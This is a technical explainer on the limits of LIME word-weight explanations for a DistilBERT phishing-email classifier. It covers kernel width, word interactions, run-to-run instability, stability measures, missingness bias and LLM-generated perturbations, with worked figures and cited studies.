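With a very wide kernel, π(t) is 1 for all masked emails, and this ratio equals (1/12)/(1/6) = 0.50. At the default width it is 0.0530/0.0837, or about 0.63. Under the second rule, "confirm" matters only if "identity" is masked, which has probability 1 − t. Its weight is therefore 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 with the wide kernel and 1 − 0.63 = 0.37 at the default width. These figures are for long emails. For an email with 24 distinct words, the exact formula gives weights of 0.64 and 0.36 at the default width, and every other word has a weight below 0.001 in absolute value.

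With the wide kernel, the two rules get identical word weights and the same R². Both words survive in a third of the masked emails, exactly one survives in another third, and neither survives in the rest. For the "both" rule, the surrogate predicts −1/6 plus 0.5 for each word present, which gives 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6 where the actual outputs are 1, 0 and 0. The mean squared error is 1/18 and the variance of the output is 2/9, so R² is 1 − (1/18)/(2/9) = 0.75. For the "either" rule, the intercept is +1/6 and the errors are the same size. The two surrogates differ only in their intercepts, which a list of word weights omits.

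| | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output if one word is deleted | 1 | 0 |
| Weight of each word, very wide kernel | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R², very wide kernel | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Surrogate's output for the full email, very wide kernel | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Weight of each word, default width | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| R², default width | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The default width does separate the rules, but an analyst sees only one list of weights and can't tell from a weight of 0.37 that removing the word would change nothing. R² doesn't help much, because the surrogate's squared errors are equally large for both rules at the default width too. The "either" rule has a lower R² only because its output varies less.

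The classifier outputs 1 for the email being explained, but the two wide-kernel surrogates return 0.83 and 1.17. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME also systematically missed the model's output for the case it was explaining on standard datasets. Their own method forces the linear model to match the classifier on that case. LIME sometimes fitted the surrounding cases more closely than their method did, which they attribute to LIME not having this constraint.

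A worse case is a rule that flags an email if it names exactly one of two companies. For an email that names both, LIME with the wide kernel gives each name a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.50 = 0, even though the output depends only on these two names. R² would also be 0, so an analyst who could see it would at least know that something was wrong. At the default width, each name gets a weight of about −0.27, although deleting either one raises the output by 1.

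A narrower kernel brings the weights closer to the effect of deleting a single word, because copies with few words missing dominate the fit. It also leaves fewer copies with much influence on the fit, so the weights become noisier. Changing the width can even change a weight's sign, although the classifier stays the same. Mardaoui and Garreau show a review in which the weight of "came" is negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. *Regional Explanations* reports that a slight change in width changed the sign of 20 per cent of LIME's coefficients for a random forest trained on German credit data.

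### Why confident verdicts get small weights

Phishing emails often contain more than two warning signs. If any one of p words is enough for the verdict, putting a word back matters only when all the other p − 1 have gone. The chance of that is (1 − t)ᵖ⁻¹, and with a very wide kernel the average works out as

β = 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

| Words that are each enough | Weight of each, very wide kernel | Weight of each, default width | R², very wide kernel |
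|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.0065 | 0.25 |

With ten such words, any one of them would be enough for the classifier to label the email phishing, yet each gets a weight that looks like noise. With the wide kernel, the ten weights sum to only 0.45, while the intercept is 0.68. The surrogate therefore overshoots for the full email, at 1.14, and predicts 0.68 for an email with no words left, where the classifier would return 0. This happens because almost every masked email still contains at least one of the ten words, so the classifier outputs 1 nearly every time and the fitted surrogate gives the words little weight.

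This is how a classifier can be very confident while LIME gives every word a small weight. When an email contains more evidence of phishing, deleting some of it is less likely to change the verdict, so each word's weight is smaller. This may be why the largest weight in Sajad's example email is only 0.0542 at a probability of 0.99. But a classifier that labels almost any fragment of text "phishing" would also produce a high intercept and small weights. Deleting all the suspicious words at once would help to distinguish the two explanations, since the probability should fall sharply in the first case and stay high in the second.

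Small weights don't show that a verdict is robust, either. If the classifier needed all ten words, deleting any one of them would reverse the verdict, yet LIME would again give each word a weight of 0.045 with the wide kernel and about 0.08 with the default width.

The softmax function also distorts the word weights. If the log-odds were a sum, starting at −4 with ten words adding 1.5 each, LIME would give the words small weights when fitted to probabilities but would recover 1.5 for each when fitted to the log-odds. Developers can remove this part of the distortion by explaining raw scores, although users may find those harder to interpret. The redundancy that attention creates by averaging remains on either scale.

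### Negation, repeated words and pieces of words

A bank's genuine email might read "we will never ask for your password". A classifier that flags "password" unless "never" also appears would return 0 for this email. Deleting "never" would raise the output to 1, and deleting "password" would leave it at 0. At the default width, LIME gives "never" −0.63 and "password" +0.37. The negative weight has the right sign but is too small. The positive weight comes entirely from masked emails that have lost "never", and it would lead the bank's customer to think, wrongly, that "password" counted against the email.

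Interactions of this kind may cause some of the strange signs on word weights in published explanations. In another email that Sajad's classifier labelled phishing, with a probability of 0.98, "deletion" and "reset" had negative weights. The weights could be negative because the words lower the phishing probability in fragments of the email, even if they don't lower it in the whole email.

Contractions are also a problem because LIME's default rule for splitting text turns "don't" into "don" and "t", which gives the negation two weights. The "t" shares its weight with the "t" in any "can't" or "won't" in the email, and a masked copy may contain "don'" without the "t".

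Repeating a word has the opposite effect to using a synonym. If an email contains "verify" and "confirm" and either is enough for a phishing verdict, each gets a weight of 0.37. If it contains "verify" twice and one occurrence is enough, LIME by default deletes both together and gives the word a weight of 1. The repeated word looks nearly three times as important as either synonym, although both emails contain the same amount of redundant evidence. If LIME is set to treat each occurrence separately, each "verify" gets 0.37. "Your" occurs twice in Sajad's example email, which could explain part of its lead over "identity".

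The theory is also less certain for repeated words. Lopardo and colleagues assume that all tokens are different, but expect the formula to hold if no word makes up much of the text. Over the full set of test reviews, which contain repetitions, the average Euclidean distance between LIME's weights and those predicted by the formula was 0.808. They regard this as good agreement.

LIME's word weights don't show how the transformer processes the individual pieces of a word that its tokenizer has split. DistilBERT receives "escalation" as "es", "cala" and so on, and each piece has its own attention and its own value vector. LIME removes the whole word, so its weight covers the pieces together. This helps users, since "cala" means nothing to them, but it complicates comparisons with methods that score pieces. Researchers have to combine the pieces' scores first, and a disagreement with LIME may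 then come from how they combined them.

### When a word weight is faithful

The most natural reading of a weight of 0.30 is that the classifier's output would have been 0.30 lower without the word. This is correct if the word has about the same effect whichever other words are missing. In the formula for the limit, Δⱼ is then a constant, and LIME returns it at any kernel width. The condition applies to each word separately, so "invoice" can have a faithful weight in an email where "confirm" and "identity" interact strongly, provided "invoice" doesn't interact with any other word.

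Three other things have to be true. LIME must have used enough masked emails that adding more would barely change the weights. The final fit must include every word that matters, because otherwise the weights of the displayed words include some of the effect of those left out. And the classifier's reaction to text with missing words must be a fair guide to its reaction to normal text, which is a strong assumption for a transformer.

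Checking the main condition takes few runs of the classifier. For an email with 24 distinct words, deleting each word alone takes 24 runs and deleting every pair takes 276, far fewer in total than the 5,000 that LIME uses by default. Two words don't interact if deleting both lowers the output by the sum of the drops from deleting each alone. This test would detect the "either" rule, since deleting one word has no effect and deleting both brings the output down to 0. With three or more redundant words, testing pairs isn't enough, and the developer would have to keep deleting the top-ranked words until the verdict changes.

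If the check fails, the weight may still support a weaker claim. A word that raises the output in some masked emails and never lowers it in others will get a positive weight, so the sign is right even when the size isn't. The weight is also, by construction, an accurate average of the word's effect across copies of the email with words randomly removed. An email service could truthfully say this about "identity". But saying that it flagged the email because of "identity" is a claim about the complete email, which the service would have to test by deleting the word and running the classifier again.

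In the one-layer network of Lopardo and colleagues, LIME's weights approximately match what each word contributes through attention, but only because padding keeps the attention shares nearly constant. Nobody has derived an equivalent result for six layers with feed-forward networks in between, as in DistilBERT. For that model, even a weight that passes every check describes only how the output responds to deletions, which isn't enough to support claims about the network's internal computation.

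## Why repeated runs give different explanations

Sajad's DistilBERT returns the same probability every time it reads the example email. But LIME draws its masked emails at random, so an analyst who reran the explanation might find "unauthorized" above "identity" instead of below it. Different kernel widths also produce different weights, even with so many masked emails that chance has little effect. And because LIME shows only the top words, a tiny change in weight can replace one word on the list with another.

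### The random draw

If a classifier's output were an exact sum of word contributions, every run would return practically the same weights, because a linear model fits such data without error whichever masked emails LIME draws. The variation between runs arises because words interact, which leaves errors in the fit. Let s be the typical size of those errors and n the number of masked emails. For an email with many distinct words, the standard error of a word weight, meaning its typical distance from the value it would settle on with unlimited masked emails, is roughly

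SE ≈ (s/√n) · √E[π(t)² · t(1 − t)] / E[π(t) · t(1 − t)]

where t is again the share of words kept and π(t) the kernel weight. At the default width this comes to √0.0572/0.0837, or about 2.9, times s/√n. The formula assumes that the errors are about equally large however many words are missing.

Sajad doesn't report s. If it were 0.1, each weight would have a standard error of 0.004 with 5,000 masked emails and 0.009 with 1,000. The weights for "identity" and "unauthorized" differ by 0.0072. If that is the true gap, a new run would swap their order about 10 per cent of the time with 5,000 masked emails and 29 per cent of the time with 1,000. "Your" leads by more and would almost always stay first with 5,000 masked emails.

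Mardaoui and Garreau proved how many masked emails are enough in the worst case. For a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, the whole set of weights will be within a distance ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − η, if

n ≥ 2⁹ · 70⁴ · d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

where d is the number of distinct words and ν the kernel width. For an email with 100 distinct words at the default width of 0.25, d⁹ is 10¹⁸ and e^(10/ν²) is e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the full bound is about 4 × 10¹⁰⁰ masked emails. Only about 10³⁰ different masked copies of the email exist. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a run with 5,000.

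The bound is so large partly because the proof treats every masked email as if it had the same kernel weight as the empty one, only 0.0003. Mardaoui and Garreau also suspect that the true dependence on d is weaker. In their experiments, 100 runs of LIME agreed about as well on a review with 52 distinct words as on one with 29. This fits the rough formula above, which doesn't include d. With only 50 masked copies, though, LIME's word weights varied greatly between runs. These experiments used simple decision rules and linear models, so they don't show how large s is for a transformer.

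### Settings and near-ties

Using more masked emails reduces the noise in the weights, but changing the kernel width changes the values they converge to. In the review where "came" has a negative weight with a narrow kernel and a positive weight with a wider one, both results could be reproducible. The change of sign suggests that "came" lowers the output when most of the review is present and raises it when much of the review is missing.

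The standard-error formula implies that reducing the width from 0.25 to 0.05 requires about eight times as many masked emails for the same standard error, if s stays the same. Mardaoui and Garreau's weights were indeed more spread out at 0.05. *OptiLIME* (2020) proposes automatically choosing the width that gives the highest stability with an acceptable local fit. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the width that gives repeatable answers may not be the one that gives the best description of the complete email.

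The selection step can turn small differences between runs into different lists of features. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest trained on breast cancer data, with 1,000 altered copies per run. Each run picked the five most important of 30 features, but only three features appeared in every run. LIME does a final refit on the selected features, so when a word drops out of the list, the weights of the others can also change.

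Phishing emails are especially prone to near-ties between word weights. If any one of ten words is enough for the verdict, all ten weights converge to the same value as the number of masked emails grows. The order of those words in a given run is then random, however many masked emails LIME uses.

### Measuring how well runs agree

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two indices for repeated runs on the same case. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected words that two runs have in common, taken over every pair of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights. For each word, it takes the share of pairs of runs in which the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the weight overlap, then averages these shares over all the words.

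Neither index considers the order of the words, which rank-biased overlap (RBO) does:

RBO = (1 − p) Σₖ pᵏ⁻¹ Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the share of the top k words that two lists have in common, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller p gives more weight to the top of the list.

Suppose three runs on Sajad's email return these top three words:

- Run 1: your, identity, unauthorized
- Run 2: your, unauthorized, confirm
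- Run 3: identity, your, unauthorized

The table also includes the Jaccard index, which is the number of words that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. For RBO, p is 0.5, and the agreement at third place is assumed to continue further down the lists.

| Runs compared | Share in common | Jaccard index | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
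| 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.78 (VSI) | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Runs 1 and 3 match perfectly on the first two measures, but their RBO is lower than that of runs 1 and 2 because they rank different words first. A claim that LIME is "80 per cent stable" therefore means little without the name of the measure. Researchers have not settled on a single measure. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) reports VSI, while *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages a rank correlation over all pairs of runs.

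A high CSI doesn't mean that the weights are precise, because CSI counts two runs as agreeing on a word when the intervals around its weight overlap. For example, if "identity" has a weight of 0.035 ± 0.008 in one run and 0.047 ± 0.008 in another, CSI counts this as agreement. If the intervals are calculated correctly, those of two independent runs will overlap more than 99 per cent of the time, however noisy the weights are, because using fewer masked emails makes the weights noisier but also widens the intervals. The width of the intervals is a better guide to precision, and a developer can estimate it from a single run.

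### Results for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) trained these three transformers on three collections of texts and tested LIME on them. They generated explanations using between 1,000 and 7,000 masked copies and compared each with the explanation from 5,000 copies.

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
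|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of medical symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Burger and colleagues don't name the measure behind these percentages, but it is probably RBO, which they use in the rest of the paper. If so, the rows aren't strictly comparable. When two lists differ only in the order of their top two words, RBO equals p, which elsewhere in the paper is 0.32 for the gender-bias sentences, 0.49 for the symptoms and 0.75 for the reviews. The same swap would therefore lower the score for a short sentence much more than for a film review.

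The number of masked copies barely affects the values that the weights converge to, so these differences are mostly sampling noise, including noise in the 5,000-copy explanation used as the standard. Repeated runs on the same text, with the same classifier and settings, support this because their top words also differed. For the film reviews, with 4,500 copies per run, 82 to 83 per cent of the top five words stayed in the top five, depending on the transformer. For the symptom descriptions, with 2,500 copies per run, 76 to 88 per cent of the top three words stayed in the top three.

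Many emails are as long as these reviews, for which Burger and colleagues found that below about 4,000 copies, even slight changes in that number produced significantly different explanations. If a developer explains a long email with 1,000 masked copies to save time, the standard errors are more than twice as large as with 5,000, and more words could plausibly take each place on the list. An analyst should expect some of the words to change on a second run and shouldn't treat the order of words with similar weights as meaningful. Interpreto's default of 100 copies is riskier still, because an email with 150 distinct words would have more weights than data points, and the fit would depend heavily on the surrogate's penalty for large weights.

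The figures may not carry over exactly to phishing detectors that use the LIME package. Burger and colleagues used the version of LIME in the ELI5 library, and none of their texts were emails.

### Remedies and their cost

S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, decides during the run how many altered copies it needs. It selects features one at a time, and at each step it tests whether the leading candidate would probably beat the runner-up again in a new draw. If the lead is too small, it calculates a larger sample size and starts again:

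n′ = n · (z required / z observed)²

where z is the lead divided by its standard error. If 1,000 copies give a lead of 0.8 standard errors and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME will ask for about 4,200. A lead half as large would need four times as many.

On the breast cancer data, the average Jaccard index for the top five features rose from 0.59 with LIME to 0.85 with S-LIME. Zhou and colleagues also explained a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 values per patient. For two patients, the index rose from 0.26 to 1.00 and from 0.18 to 0.78. But S-LIME could use up to 10,000 copies on the cancer data and 100,000 on the sepsis data, while LIME had 1,000 on both, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from testing each step rather than from using more copies. Zhou and colleagues didn't try S-LIME on text. On a phishing email with several equally important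 words, it would probably reach its limit without settling their order. With a limit of 100,000 copies, the transformer would run 20 times as often as it does with LIME's default.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) proposed GLIME to make LIME's explanations more stable with fewer queries. They traced LIME's instability on images to a kernel that gives almost every altered copy a negligible weight. At their default width, a copy missing a single region of the picture has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pulls all the explanation's weights towards zero, so chance decides their ranking. Their variant GLIME-Binomial uses the kernel to set how often each kind of copy is drawn, then counts every drawn copy equally. With unlimited copies, both methods give the same explanation weights.

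Tan and colleagues ran each method ten times on 100 photographs. At the default width, the Jaccard index for LIME's top 20 regions was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, while GLIME-Binomial reached 0.95 with 128. GLIME-Binomial was also more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews classified by DistilBERT. However, the kernel in the LIME package's text version reduces weights much less than the one in their analysis, giving a masked email with half its words missing a weight of 0.50. Under the assumptions behind the standard error above, drawing masked emails in proportion to that kernel would save only about a quarter of the queries.

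DLIME fits the linear model to real training examples instead of random copies. It groups the training data into clusters and uses the examples in the cluster closest to the case in question. Every run gives the same result, and the classifier only has to process the examples in that cluster. But Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor where training examples are scarce, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the method needs access to the training data. With email, a cluster also provides little evidence about how each word affects the verdict, because few other emails contain the same words in different combinations.

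BayLIME keeps the random copies but replaces ridge regression with a Bayesian version, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the weights, such as those from another explanation method. The stronger the prior, the less the weights vary between runs and the less they depend on how the classifier responded. BayLIME needs no extra queries, but a wrong prior will make the explanation consistently wrong. *Green LIME* (2025) used design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which cases to measure, to select LIME's copies.

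A developer can also reduce the noise without a new method, by averaging the weights from several runs. Averaging ten runs of 5,000 masked emails gives nearly the same result as one run of 50,000, and it cuts the standard error by a factor of about three. The developer could also use the variation across the ten runs to show analysts an error bar next to each weight.

### Identical explanations can all be wrong

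If two runs on the same email give the word "identity" weights of opposite sign, at least one of them has the sign wrong. Users who notice such contradictions have good reason to distrust the explanations, so some stability is necessary for trust. But a developer can make the explanations stable without making them more accurate. The LIME package lets a developer fix the random seed, the number that determines which masked emails the program draws. Every run then returns identical weights, and VSI, CSI and RBO all reach their maximum, although the sampling error is as large as before and users can no longer see it.

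GLIME-Binomial's high scores may illustrate a similar problem. According to Tan and colleagues' formula, each region of an image has about a one in nine million chance of being removed at the default width. For an image with 40 regions, all 1,024 copies in a run would almost always be unaltered, so they would contain no information about how any region affects the model's output. Yet the reported Jaccard index for this setting is 0.998, compared with 0.725 and 0.661 at widths of 1 and 5, where the copies do differ. If the experiments followed the formula, the explanations were most stable when the copies provided almost no information about the regions.

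More natural copies don't necessarily make explanations more stable either. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ten runs on each of 100 images, using a measure on which 1 means all the rankings agree. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, while two variants that fill the gaps with realistic image content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so choosing a method by stability alone would favor the least realistic images.

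Visani and colleagues acknowledge that good scores on their indices show only that runs agree, and that the explanations may still be unfaithful to the model. Even with unlimited masked emails, if either "confirm" or "identity" is enough for a phishing verdict, every run would give the same misleading weights. Comparing runs can't reveal this error, so the developer has to compare the explanation with the classifier's own outputs, for example by deleting the words or checking the surrogate's R².

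## What happens when the classifier reads emails with words removed

The average masked email is missing about half its words, and DistilBERT's training data included almost no text like that. The table shows what different amounts of deletion do to Sajad's example email, which has 24 distinct words.

| Distinct words deleted | Text the classifier receives | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (about 10%) | Our security team detected unauthorized linked to your account. Failure to confirm your identity within 30 minutes may result in escalation and service termination. | 0.99 |
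| 12 (50%) | Our team detected actions to account. Failure to identity minutes result and service. | 0.50 |
| 22 (about 90%) | your. your legal. | 0.02 |

The first copy could pass for a carelessly typed email. A person can partly guess the topic of the second, but an email service would be unlikely to receive anything like it. Nobody could tell whether the third is phishing, yet the classifier still returns a probability. That probability may depend little on the remaining words. For example, if the shortest messages in the training data were mostly legitimate, the classifier may treat any three-word text as legitimate.

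### When gaps push the verdict one way

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) use the term "missingness bias" for a classifier's systematic shift towards one class when parts of the input are missing. In their main example, an image classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when they black out parts of the scan that don't contain the tumour.

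They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class before and after random removal:

bias = Σ q ln(q/p)

where p is a class's share of the verdicts on complete inputs, q is its share on altered inputs, and the sum runs over the classes. If a detector labels half of a test set "phishing" when the emails are complete and 80 per cent when they have gaps, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. Phishing needs some care here, because deleting a request for a password ought to make some emails look legitimate. A shift isn't always a fault.

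Suppose that gaps alone lower the probability for the example email linearly, from 0.99 with no words missing to 0.50 with all of them missing, regardless of which words are removed. LIME's linear surrogate would fit this decline exactly, so it would divide the 0.49 equally among the email's 26 words. Each word would get 0.019, and "your", which occurs twice, would get 0.038. That would be more than half of each of the three largest weights Sajad reports, and none of it would reflect what the words mean.

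A shift of this kind mostly preserves the ranking of the words but distorts the sizes of their weights and can reverse their signs. Sajad's run probably didn't contain an upward shift that large, because "to" also occurs twice and its weight is negative. A shift in the other direction, with fragments looking more like phishing than they should, would lower every weight and could help explain the negative weight on "termination". Developers can check for such a shift by deleting random words from a few hundred known legitimate emails and counting how many the classifier then flags.

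Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. They fit a linear formula to its raw scores so that the verdicts on altered inputs match those on complete ones. With two classes, the formula has only six parameters. They recommend fitting a separate formula for each proportion of missing features, because the bias tends to grow as more are removed. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, tables and exam questions, but they report better LIME explanations only for brain scans. It is also awkward for phishing, because it favours keeping the original verdict even when the evidence for it has been removed.

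### What to put in the gap

By default, LIME deletes the word from the text, so removing "identity" from "confirm your identity within 30 minutes" leaves "confirm your within 30 minutes". A developer can instead fill the gap in several ways, and each method tests something different.

| Method | What the classifier receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "confirm your within 30 minutes" | What if the sender had left the word out? |
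| Unknown-word token | A token for text outside the vocabulary | What if the tokenizer couldn't represent the word? |
| Mask token | A token that marks a hidden word | What if a word stood here, but the text didn't show which? |
| Attention mask | The full text, with attention to "identity" blocked | What would the network compute without this position? |
| Likely word | "confirm your account within 30 minutes" | How does this word compare with others that could stand here? |

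Deletion moves later words forward, so some of the change in DistilBERT's output may come from their new positions. The other four methods can keep the remaining words in place.

The unknown-word token is a poor substitute for a missing word. BERT's tokenizer splits rare words into pieces and seldom needs the token, so the network has had little chance to learn what it means. RoBERTa's tokenizer can encode any text without it. The LIME package's default placeholder is the made-up word "UNKWORDZ", which BERT's tokenizer breaks into several meaningless pieces that are repeated at every gap. The choice of placeholder affects every weight because LIME measures each word against its placeholder, as the attention formula of Lopardo and colleagues shows for a single layer.

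BERT's pre-training included the mask token, although fine-tuning may partly erase what a network learned about it. Because BERT was trained to predict masked words, it may largely reconstruct "identity" after "confirm your". Masking the word would then remove less information than it appears to.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) replaces a word with many likely alternatives and averages the results:

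p(phishing | rest) = Σ p(phishing | w, rest) · p(w | rest)

Here "rest" is the email without the word, w is a candidate replacement, and BERT supplies the probability of each candidate. Suppose BERT gives "identity" and "account" a 40 per cent chance each and "attendance" 20 per cent, and the detector returns 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 for the three versions. The average is 0.91, so removing "identity" lowers the probability by 0.08. With the same detector, the fall would have been only 0.005 if BERT's probabilities had been 50 per cent each for "identity" and "account" and zero for "attendance".

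Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested every method in the table except the unknown-word token, and also tested a vector of zeros. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two tasks, judging the sentiment of film-review sentences and deciding how two sentences are logically related. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Because the same tokens were missing for each method, they attributed any difference in accuracy between methods to how unfamiliar the altered text was.

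The attention mask and the mask token did best. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did. Replacing the removed words with likely ones was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, which is surprising because it should produce the most natural text.

Filling gaps with likely words keeps the text natural but can change its meaning. If BERT fills a gap in a hostile review with "wonderful", the classifier should change its verdict, but this test counts the change as an error. To save time, Hase and colleagues also used only one random removal for likely words, whereas they took a majority vote over ten for the other methods. The result is a good reason to prefer the attention mask to deletion, but a weaker reason to reject likely words.

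### Training the classifier on text with gaps

Hase and colleagues argue that when removing words changes a single trained classifier's output, the removal is clearly the cause. They therefore reject a common objection to out-of-distribution inputs, that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the text looked strange. They object instead that the resulting explanation reflects things nobody wants it to reflect.

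They illustrate this with a BERT classifier that learns to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. If the developer explains each rating by swapping the word for the mask token, every explanation compares the word's rating with the mask token's. No training example determined the mask token's rating, so it depends largely on the network's starting parameters and training settings. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data. By the same argument, two phishing detectors that differ only in their random seed could agree on every complete email and still get different word weights.

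Hase and colleagues therefore add a second copy of each text to the training batches, with the original label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens. After this training, BERT lost up to 22.9 points less accuracy when tokens were missing, and the differences between deleting tokens, replacing them with the mask token and hiding them with the attention mask almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. A loss of that size would mean 7,000 more mistakes a day for a filter that sorts a million emails daily.

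The retraining also changed how important LIME's top words appeared. On a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing those words lowered an ordinary BERT's confidence by 52 points on average but a retrained BERT's by only 36. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme. If so, the ordinary BERT's confidence fell further partly because text with missing words was unfamiliar to it.

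Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar method that covers every masking rate from 0 to 100 per cent. They leave half of each batch intact and mask the other half, choosing a rate at random for each text. They found no loss of accuracy with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, the larger version of RoBERTa failed to train properly in up to three runs out of five.

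They also tested the classifiers on texts with every token masked. This leaves only the text's length as information, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. The classifiers met that standard after masked fine-tuning but not after ordinary fine-tuning. In a statistical test on the network's internal vectors, masked texts consistently resembled familiar inputs only after masked fine-tuning. One small dataset, with about 7,500 training examples, was a partial exception, perhaps because the training was too short to erase the mask token's meaning. Sajad's detector, with about 13,000 emails, might be similar.

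Madsen and colleagues then measured faithfulness by masking the words each method ranked highest and tracking the classifier's accuracy, on a scale where 0 is no better than masking at random. For film-review sentences, a method that masks each word alone scored 171 per cent and Integrated Gradients scored 106 per cent. Scores can pass 100 because methods that separate positive from negative words can push the classifier to the wrong answer. The first method is closely related to LIME, so the result is encouraging, but they didn't test LIME itself. They also didn't measure faithfulness after ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the measure invalid there, so it is unknown how much the training improves explanations.

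Masked training gives the surrogate a meaningful output to approximate. Hase and colleagues argue that an ideal classifier trained this way would base its prediction on the evidence still visible, so its output for a masked email would be the probability of phishing given only the remaining words. With no words left, that probability would be close to the share of phishing in the training data. The developer would have to remove words during training in the same way LIME does, and then deploy the retrained classifier, because its explanations don't describe the old one.

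### Letting a language model fill the gaps

A developer who can't retrain the classifier can try to give it better text. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) have a large language model write the altered copies, which can use words that aren't in the original and together must cover every class. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that free rewriting changes vocabulary, tone and grammar all at once, so the surrogate can't separate their effects. Their method fixes which words must stay and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the other slots. It uses only 20 copies per text, and instructs the model to preserve the classifier's verdict in half of them and reverse it in the other half.

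Mihaila and colleagues explained a BERT classifier's verdicts on 150 short texts and compared the rankings with words people had marked as important. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Film-review sentiment | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
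| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a classifier may not use the words that people mark. LIME's scores are also suspicious. A score of 0.255 means that LIME consistently ranked the marked words low, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken text gives LIME no signal about grammar, but having no signal would produce a score near 0.5.

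One possible cause is a reversed sign. By default, the LIME package explains class 1, which means "acceptable" in the grammar dataset, but the test used only unacceptable sentences. The same mistake on an even mix of positive and negative reviews would produce a score near 0.5, as in the first column. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's kernel width as 0.75 and call it the default, but the default for text is 25 in the package's units. The size of LIME-LLM's advantage over ordinary LIME is therefore doubtful.

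With fluent copies, the explanation also depends on which replacement words the language model chooses. Suppose the detector ignores "identity" but treats "attendance" as a sign of ordinary office mail. If the language model writes "confirm your attendance", the phishing probability falls. The surrogate records only that "identity" is missing, so it gives "identity" a positive weight. LIME-LLM makes this error more likely because, when generating copies meant to reverse the verdict, it favors masking words that already seem important. The surrogate then attributes the replacements' effects to those words. With only 20 copies, the surrogate for Sajad's email would also have more weights than data points.

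LIME-LLM's results depend on which language model it uses. On film reviews, it scored 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the hate-speech texts, which Mihaila and colleagues attribute to language models refusing to paraphrase abuse. A model might also refuse to write variations on a phishing email. Neither method has been tested on texts as long as many emails.

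Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues tested the text generator's influence more directly in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (2024). They ran an explanation method called XPROAX with two generators that had the same structure but different training objectives. They edited each review as the explanation suggested and measured the fall in the classifier's confidence, which averaged 0.567 with one generator and 0.332 with the other. For the review "stay the hell away from this book", the weaker generator offered "where s roy with the rest?" as a similar text, and an explanation fitted to such sentences reveals little about the original review.

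Cai and colleagues' method, XPROB, starts from real texts of the opposite class and inserts words from the original where they are likely to fit, based on counts of neighbouring words in a collection of texts. A developer can trace every edit, which is not possible with any neural generator. On restaurant reviews classified by BERT, edits based on XPROB lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.760, compared with 0.366 for LIME. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that XPROB had an advantage because it also suggests new words to insert, while LIME can only suggest words to remove.

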